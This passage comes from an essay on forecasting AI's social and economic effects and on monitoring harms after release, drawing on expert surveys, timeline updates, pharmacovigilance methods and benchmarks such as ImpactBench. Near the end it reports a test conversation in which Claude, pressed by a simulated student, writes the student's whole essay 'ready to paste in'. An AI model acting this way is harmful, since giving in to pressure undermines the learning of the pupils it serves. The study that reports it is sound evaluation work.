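Whether the forecast is on course depends on how the share is assumed to grow from 4.1% to 18%. If it grew by the same number of percentage points each year, it would have reached about 8% by August 2026, and both readings would be well behind. If it grew by the same percentage each year, it would have been about 5.9% in the second quarter and 6.3% in August, so the first reading would be slightly ahead and the second behind. The estimates are too rough to show which description is right. Murphy and colleagues took 4.1% as the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, which includes both readings from 2026.

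The wrong starting figure also makes the experts' answers ambiguous. An expert who saw 2% and answered 18% might have expected a rise of 16 percentage points or a ninefold increase. From the revised starting figure, a 16-point rise would give about 20%, and a ninefold increase about 37%. The answer alone doesn't show which the expert had in mind, though the expert's written reasons might.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey in which panellists forecast the share of new employees at 15 leading technology companies who would have no more than a year's experience. The share was 15% in 2019 and 2023 but had since fallen to 7%. The median expert expected it to stay close to 7% up to 2040, while superforecasters expected it to recover to 10% by then. Some panellists attributed the low figure to AI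 and others to the wider economy.

The forecast for 2026 can't be scored until the whole year's hires are counted. But it was not an early warning, because the share had already halved and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had published the first version of their payroll study three months before the survey opened. Economists still disagreed about the cause a year later. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve judged AI's effects on the labour market to be small and somewhat mixed so far.

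Panellists in the same survey predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had together solved three. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, which makes the forecasting error look larger than it was.

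The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon has fared similarly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median, and it covered about 84% of the increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours that experts expected over more than eight months.

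The experts also seem to have accepted the trend for the current year but, oddly, expected it to slow sharply afterwards. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means the horizon doubles about every seven months. The median expert gave 2030 as the year by which AI had an even chance of completing eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours by then means each doubling takes roughly two and a half to three years. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but people who simply distrust exponential growth would give much the same answers.

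Some of the panel's forecasts concern effects on people. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 15% of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from 6% at the time. In the 2026 survey, 68% of experts and 67% of the public thought that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, but only 51% of superforecasters agreed. This is one of the few disagreements in the panel that years of interviews and diaries could help settle.

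### Why one group shortened its forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. Its forecasts moved several times in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). An AI counts as an automated coder if a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

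In August the group, which had relied on METR's time horizon, partly replaced that benchmark with evidence from users. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that nobody knew how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. The group now preferred to look at how much AI was speeding up engineers at the leading companies.

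Their method extrapolates the gain from AI, which is the speed-up minus one, so engineers who work 1.5 times as fast have a gain of 0.5. If that gain doubled every six months, they would work twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months. The forecaster extends the trend until the speed-up reaches the level that an automated coder would provide. The group's dates hardly changed with this method.

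From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

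Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Taking 80% of a doubling proportionally gives almost the same answer, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.) Even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had used a model that gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The forecasters responded by keeping only the runs of their model that matched the new estimate. A model like theirs produces thousands of possible futures, each with slightly different assumptions. If 4% of 10,000 runs contain a large enough speed-up, the forecasters discard 9,600 and look at when the milestone occurs in the remaining 400. They also tried several simpler methods. The table gives some of their dates for a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would prefer a team made up only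 of AI researchers to the world's best human team working without AI.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match the November estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of recent progress in choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

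All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

The agreement between methods is weaker support than it appears, because most of them rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic. Discarding 96% of a model's runs is also a sign that something in the model may be wrong, but Lifland and colleagues could not find out what. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later.

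The METR estimate is uncertain too. The acceleration could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust the team's judgement of the redacted evidence.

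Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers some indirect support by estimating how much faster researchers would have to work for total progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power and better ideas. If each used to contribute half, and only ideas have sped up, ideas must arrive three times as fast. Finding ideas takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments has not changed, researchers must work nine times as fast, the square of three. Cotra starts with ideas arriving two to three times as fast, which requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast, and then settles on roughly tenfold because good ideas get harder to find.

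Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI was making them about 12 times as productive. The match with the calculation is encouraging, but Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain, and different assumptions could easily halve or double the result. The staff could also be mistaken, like the programmers in METR's first trial, who thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. People who work at an AI company may be especially inclined to believe in its product.

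Public benchmarks gave outsiders a weaker signal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump in spring 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration was clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models were included. Outsiders could not have made up for the missing data by watching users, since the people whose work had changed most were using models that nobody else had. Access to one unusual workplace helped, because METR could combine test results there with interviews and staff surveys.

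This still does not show that user reports are better evidence than benchmarks. The group had already made engineers' speed-up its preferred evidence in August, but the November result still surprised it. Of the four methods in the table, the one based on staff reports gives the latest date. It will have been the least accurate if the milestone arrives early in 2027, and all four will have been wrong if the milestone has not arrived by 2029.

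### The comparison that matters most

None of these scoring exercises compares ethnographers with people who extrapolate from benchmarks, so they don't show which group better predicts AI's effects. The tournament compared experts with superforecasters. The expert panel divides its experts into computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy, with no separate group for fieldworkers. Wise, Albright and Fye scored forecasts made long before there were chatbot users to observe.

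Ethnographers' record is hard to score, partly because they seldom state their findings as forecasts. Wang's conclusion that poor people in China wanted smartphones was a good description, but scoring it fairly would have required a number, a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance that at least a third of migrant workers would own a smartphone by 2013. Forecasters who work from benchmarks have an easier task, because a test score is already a number and is available on a known date. If the questions were about loneliness or junior hiring, benchmark forecasters would have the harder task.

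A fair comparison would also need many more questions than the 38 that had been resolved in the tournament after three years. If fieldworkers were right 70% of the time and benchmark forecasters 60% of the time, a study would need about 350 independent yes-or-no forecasts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

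## Turning observations into tests and warnings

If fieldworkers wrote down each observation as a claim that could turn out to be wrong, they would have a record worth checking for accuracy. Drug regulators have worked roughly this way for decades, starting from reports of suspected side effects, and several groups now propose something similar for AI.

### From a classroom to a benchmark

Suppose a teacher notices in March that pupils who write essays with a chatbot struggle to explain them. The teacher should record the date, the product and its version, and the result for every pupil, including those who don't fit the pattern. Say 5 of the 12 chatbot users could not explain their main argument, compared with 1 of the other 16 pupils. If the teacher posts the note somewhere that stamps the date, nobody can later adjust it to fit the outcome.

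A researcher who reads the note can then make a prediction that would test it. For example, they might predict that by the end of June, chatbot users in ten other schools will be at least twice as likely as other pupils to fail the same oral question. A lower ratio would count against the claim. "Chatbots are changing how pupils think" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it.

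To find out how common the behaviour is, the researcher could count how often students ask for a complete essay and get one, in logs from a company or a public collection such as the AI Observatory. This measures how many students might be at risk, but not how many are worse off.

Even if the pattern holds in other schools, the pupils who use a chatbot may be those who already found essays hard. To test whether the chatbot causes the problem, the researcher would randomly assign pupils to write with or without one and ask them all to explain their essays a week later. If 40% of those who used a chatbot can't explain their essays, compared with 20% of those who didn't, the experiment needs about 80 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group could use a chatbot that asks questions but doesn't write the essay, which would help show which of the chatbot's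 behaviours causes the problem.

The benchmark should measure that behaviour. A simulated pupil asks for an essay, and a judge checks whether the model writes it or first gets the pupil to work out an argument. Developers can run this test on every new model before release. Without the experiment, developers might spend years improving a score that has no effect on what pupils learn. But for dangerous effects such as delusions, an imperfect test now may be better than a good one after a long experiment, and some experiments would be unethical.

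### How drug regulators use reports

A drug trial with 3,000 participants has about a 26% chance of including anyone with a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Regulators therefore keep monitoring a drug after it goes on sale. As *SurVigilance* (2025) describes, they rely mainly on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send in when they suspect a side effect. Patients report voluntarily, but manufacturers must legally pass on what they learn.

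A single report proves little, because people fall ill for many reasons after taking a drug. Statisticians look for drugs whose reports mention a particular problem unusually often. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) covers several ways to do this. One of the simplest is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports about the drug that mention the problem, and *b* is the number of its other reports. The same counts for all other drugs are *c* and *d*. If 20 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention hearing loss, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports about other drugs, the ratio is 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4. Hearing loss's share of reports is four times as high for this drug as for the others, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't mean the drug quadruples the risk.

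The calculation looks attractive for AI because it does not require knowing how many people took the drug. But it detects only differences between products. If every chatbot made people equally dependent, each would have a ratio of 1 and none would stand out. Publicity can also hide a problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about a chatbot mention delusions, and a viral joke then brings in 1,000 more reports about flattery. The ratio for delusions halves, even though the number of people with delusions has not changed.

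Specialists review what the screening finds and drop most of it. NIHS, a Japanese government research institute, reports that the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,254 potential signals in 2024, about 74% of which came from its database of reports. The agency's safety committee assessed 71 signals that year. The agency had validated 39 of these, or about 3% of the number it reviewed, and member states had validated the rest. According to the trade publication Citeline, the committee made 453 recommendations from 26,000 potential signals in its first six years, and just over half of the recommendations were for changes to drug labels. Some of the other signals pointed to real side effects, which may need no new action if they are already on the label.

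To find out whether, and how often, a drug causes a problem, researchers usually need data beyond adverse event reports, such as health records of people who took the drug and similar people who did not. The US Food and Drug Administration warns visitors to its public dashboard that they cannot use reports alone to establish how often an event occurs or to compare products, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*. The law firm Reed Smith quotes the agency as explaining that some events go unreported and that the reports don't show how many people use a product.

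Doctors' first impressions can also be too broad. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe how doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination and discussed it as a general risk. Later analysis showed that the extra risk was among younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking down the reports by age and sex could have revealed this sooner.

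Collecting reports is fairly cheap. The FDA handled about 6 million reports a year in seven databases that cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 a report. That figure excludes the time people spend writing reports and the cost of follow-up studies. In March 2026 the agency began moving all seven databases to a single system.

### Why one check is not enough

Suppose researchers studying AI users collect 200 candidate signals, of which 10 are real. A screening method catches 80% of the real ones and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It flags 8 real signals and 38 false ones, so a regulator who acted on all 46 would be wrong about five times in six. The table shows what happens if the researchers put the flagged signals through further independent checks with the same error rates.

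| | Signals left | Real signals among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| After one check | 46 | 8 | 17% |
| After two checks | About 14 | About 6 | 46% |
| After three checks | About 7 | About 5 | 77% |

Each check a signal passes multiplies the odds that it is real by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 4 to 19, then 16 to 19, then 64 to 19. But each check also discards a fifth of the real effects that reach it, so three checks discard about half of the real effects.

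The checks have to be independent, meaning they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the 38 false flags come from a news story that also misleads the second check, so all 19 pass again. About 29 signals would then remain, and only 22% of them would be real. Two surveys of workers who have read the same headlines could easily fail this way, but a survey and a set of payroll records are much less likely to.

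Researchers should run cheap checks before experiments. If each of the first two checks costs $5,000 per signal and an experiment costs $200,000, running experiments on all 200 candidate signals would cost $40 million. Screening them twice and running experiments on the 14 that remain would cost about $4 million. Researchers would miss about four of the ten real effects this way, so they should keep the rejected signals on file and re-examine them if new reports arrive.

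### What AI monitoring lacks

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called a system for reporting harmful events a critical first step towards judging the costs and benefits of regulation. Some reporting duties are on the way. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points to the EU's AI Act, which provides for companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk and general-purpose systems, and to emerging laws in California. These duties would clearly cover a death but probably not a pupil's slow loss of skill, so they may miss many of the effects that fieldworkers are best placed to notice.

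Members of the public have nowhere obvious to report such effects. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that gathers individual reports about a particular AI product and analyses them together. Existing incident databases mostly collect news stories about many kinds of AI. Social media partly fills the gap. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts helped show OpenAI the scale of the flattery problem in April 2025, before the company added tests for flattery. But flattery is funny and easy to show in a screenshot, and a fault that affects a few people over several months is much less likely to spread widely.

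An organization can also collect complaints without screening them for patterns. America's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes people's complaints to their banks, which must reply. Outside researchers have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no case in which such patterns led to enforcement. A chatbot company could likewise answer every complaint without noticing that hundreds described the same problem.

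There is also no reliable count of the people exposed to AI. Health services record vaccine doses by age and sex, but chatbot companies seldom publish how many teenagers talk to a product for hours a day. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum in which posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. An observer could have seen the rise almost as it happened, but without usage figures nobody could tell how common such use was or whether GPT-4o had caused the increase.

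Better figures would reduce users' privacy. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes monitoring only group patterns, such as a sudden jump in output, and having people review anything unusual. It rules out tracking individuals across sessions. This protects users but makes it impossible to separate adaptation from changes in who uses the system, so a study of adaptation would need people who consent to being tracked.

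### Canaries chosen by experts

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed choosing warning signs in advance. They call these signs canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air. Experts start with an event that would transform society, list the milestones on the way to it, and draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would make possible. A milestone becomes a canary if many arrows lead out of it, or if progress cannot continue without it.

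One of their examples is the manipulation of voters. People who run online political campaigns would explain what holds them back, such as voters soon recognising their bots. Language experts would then work out which advances would remove that obstacle. When a canary appeared, citizens' juries or similar groups would discuss what to do before the technology was widely used.

Cremer and Whittlestone carried out only part of the method. For an example about human-level AI, they used interviews with 25 experts but drew the map of milestones themselves. The example produced three canaries, including "flexible memory", the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. None came with a test and a passing score, so two people could easily disagree about whether today's models have reached one of them.

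The method needs no private data, but it takes a lot of expert time, and Cremer and Whittlestone expect that drawing a map will often be a research project in itself. They would rather follow some false leads than miss an important change, so they favour a low threshold for calling something a canary. That is reasonable for starting a public discussion, but it would be a poor basis for banning a product, because many false signals survive a single check. Their canaries are also mostly technical advances, so the method would not have found the guilt that Replika users felt unless someone had already thought to ask about it.

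### Large trials with ordinary users

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to watch people use AI on a scale that ethnographers cannot manage. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes panels of thousands of people who would work through realistic tasks with commercial AI tools. Software would log whether they used the AI, overruled it or gave up, and participants would describe what happened in their own words. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks without people. Tasks where the script succeeded but many people failed would show what a benchmark had missed.

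Suppose a transport company wants to know which customer notices it can leave to AI. FRAME would build an imitation of the company's work, so the company would not have to hand over private records. It would recruit people who know the field and compare their results with the scripted runs. Schwartz and Waters would also use stand-in tasks to study severe emotional dependence, because exposing people to it would be unethical. But someone doing a set task for a researcher may behave quite differently from someone who is alone and upset at night.

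The March 2026 white paper presents a design but no trial results. Schwartz and Waters acknowledge that large standing panels are expensive, and want many organisations to share one set. Sponsors would pay for trials of the tools they care about but would have no say in the methods or in what FRAME publishes. A harm that no sponsor wants to pay to study could still go unexamined. FRAME looks more useful for measuring how often a known problem occurs among different kinds of users than for finding a problem that nobody has thought to put in a task.

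### Professionals' concerns as tests

ImpactBench has produced the most so far. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues held a two-day workshop and then invited researchers, clinicians, teachers and other specialists to propose tests, without needing to program. A contributor describes the behaviour to be tested, cites evidence that it matters, outlines a situation where it might occur and gives examples of good and bad replies. The team also adapted existing benchmarks. A language model drafted the measures from all this material, and experts on the team corrected them.

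For each of the 809 measures, a model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Testing ten models on these produced 48,540 conversations. The simulated user followed a plan that applied pressure at set points, such as mentioning a deadline in the third message, but adapted to the replies in between. Another model judged whether the behaviour occurred.

One of the submitted benchmarks covers the same concern as the teacher's note, testing whether a model does a student's thinking for them. The models avoided the harmful behaviours in only 23% of its evaluations. In one conversation from the wider set, a simulated student under deadline pressure asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. Claude first asked for the student's ideas, but under further pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

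These figures come from deliberately difficult conversations, so they do not show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. When several outside experts rated the same conversation, the judge agreed with the majority 83% of the time. But the experts reviewed only 18 of the 809 measures, and they considered the example conversations a proper test in 20 of 33 assessments. On one benchmark, about intruding on people's planning, every model failed every test of harmful behaviour, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the scoring before attributing the failures to the models.

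Simulated users have no privacy to protect, and computers can run their conversations quickly. Expert time is much scarcer, judging by how few measures have been reviewed. Requiring evidence keeps out passing worries, but it also slows the process. A teacher who noticed something last week would probably have to wait for a study before proposing a test.

### When a test goes stale

A good benchmark can stop measuring what matters. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026 about how they notice this. One sign is that the leading models all score so well that the test no longer separates them. Another is that the questions have leaked into training data. One developer considered a question valid only until he shared it with anyone, and estimated an expiry date for each dataset he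 published.

The world outside the test can also change. The developers mentioned a wave of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, and online communities that keep finding new ways around safeguards. One also suggested that people expect different things from a model once their community has used it for a while. If so, adaptation can make a test out of date, and only someone still watching users is likely to notice.

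People may not update a test even when they know it is outdated. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark, and the others had no plans to. One had lost the incentive to update his because he never learned whether anybody used it. Another needed new mental health data, which was hard to get, and had already held repeated training sessions because even psychiatrists disagreed about what counted as harm. The five came mostly from the researchers' own networks and cannot represent the whole field, but their reasons are specific and believable.

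Developers with industry experience said that companies keep changing their internal tests in response to user logs, complaints and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Companies rarely publish these tests, so outsiders can't check or learn from them. Li and colleagues suggest that a standards body could collect feedback on how companies use public benchmarks and pass it to the people who build those benchmarks.

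A benchmark based on the teacher's note would need the same care. Pupils might start asking the chatbot to quiz them on the essay it had written, and some might then be able to explain it well. A test that checked only who wrote the essay would still record a failure, and the teacher would probably be the first to notice the mistake.
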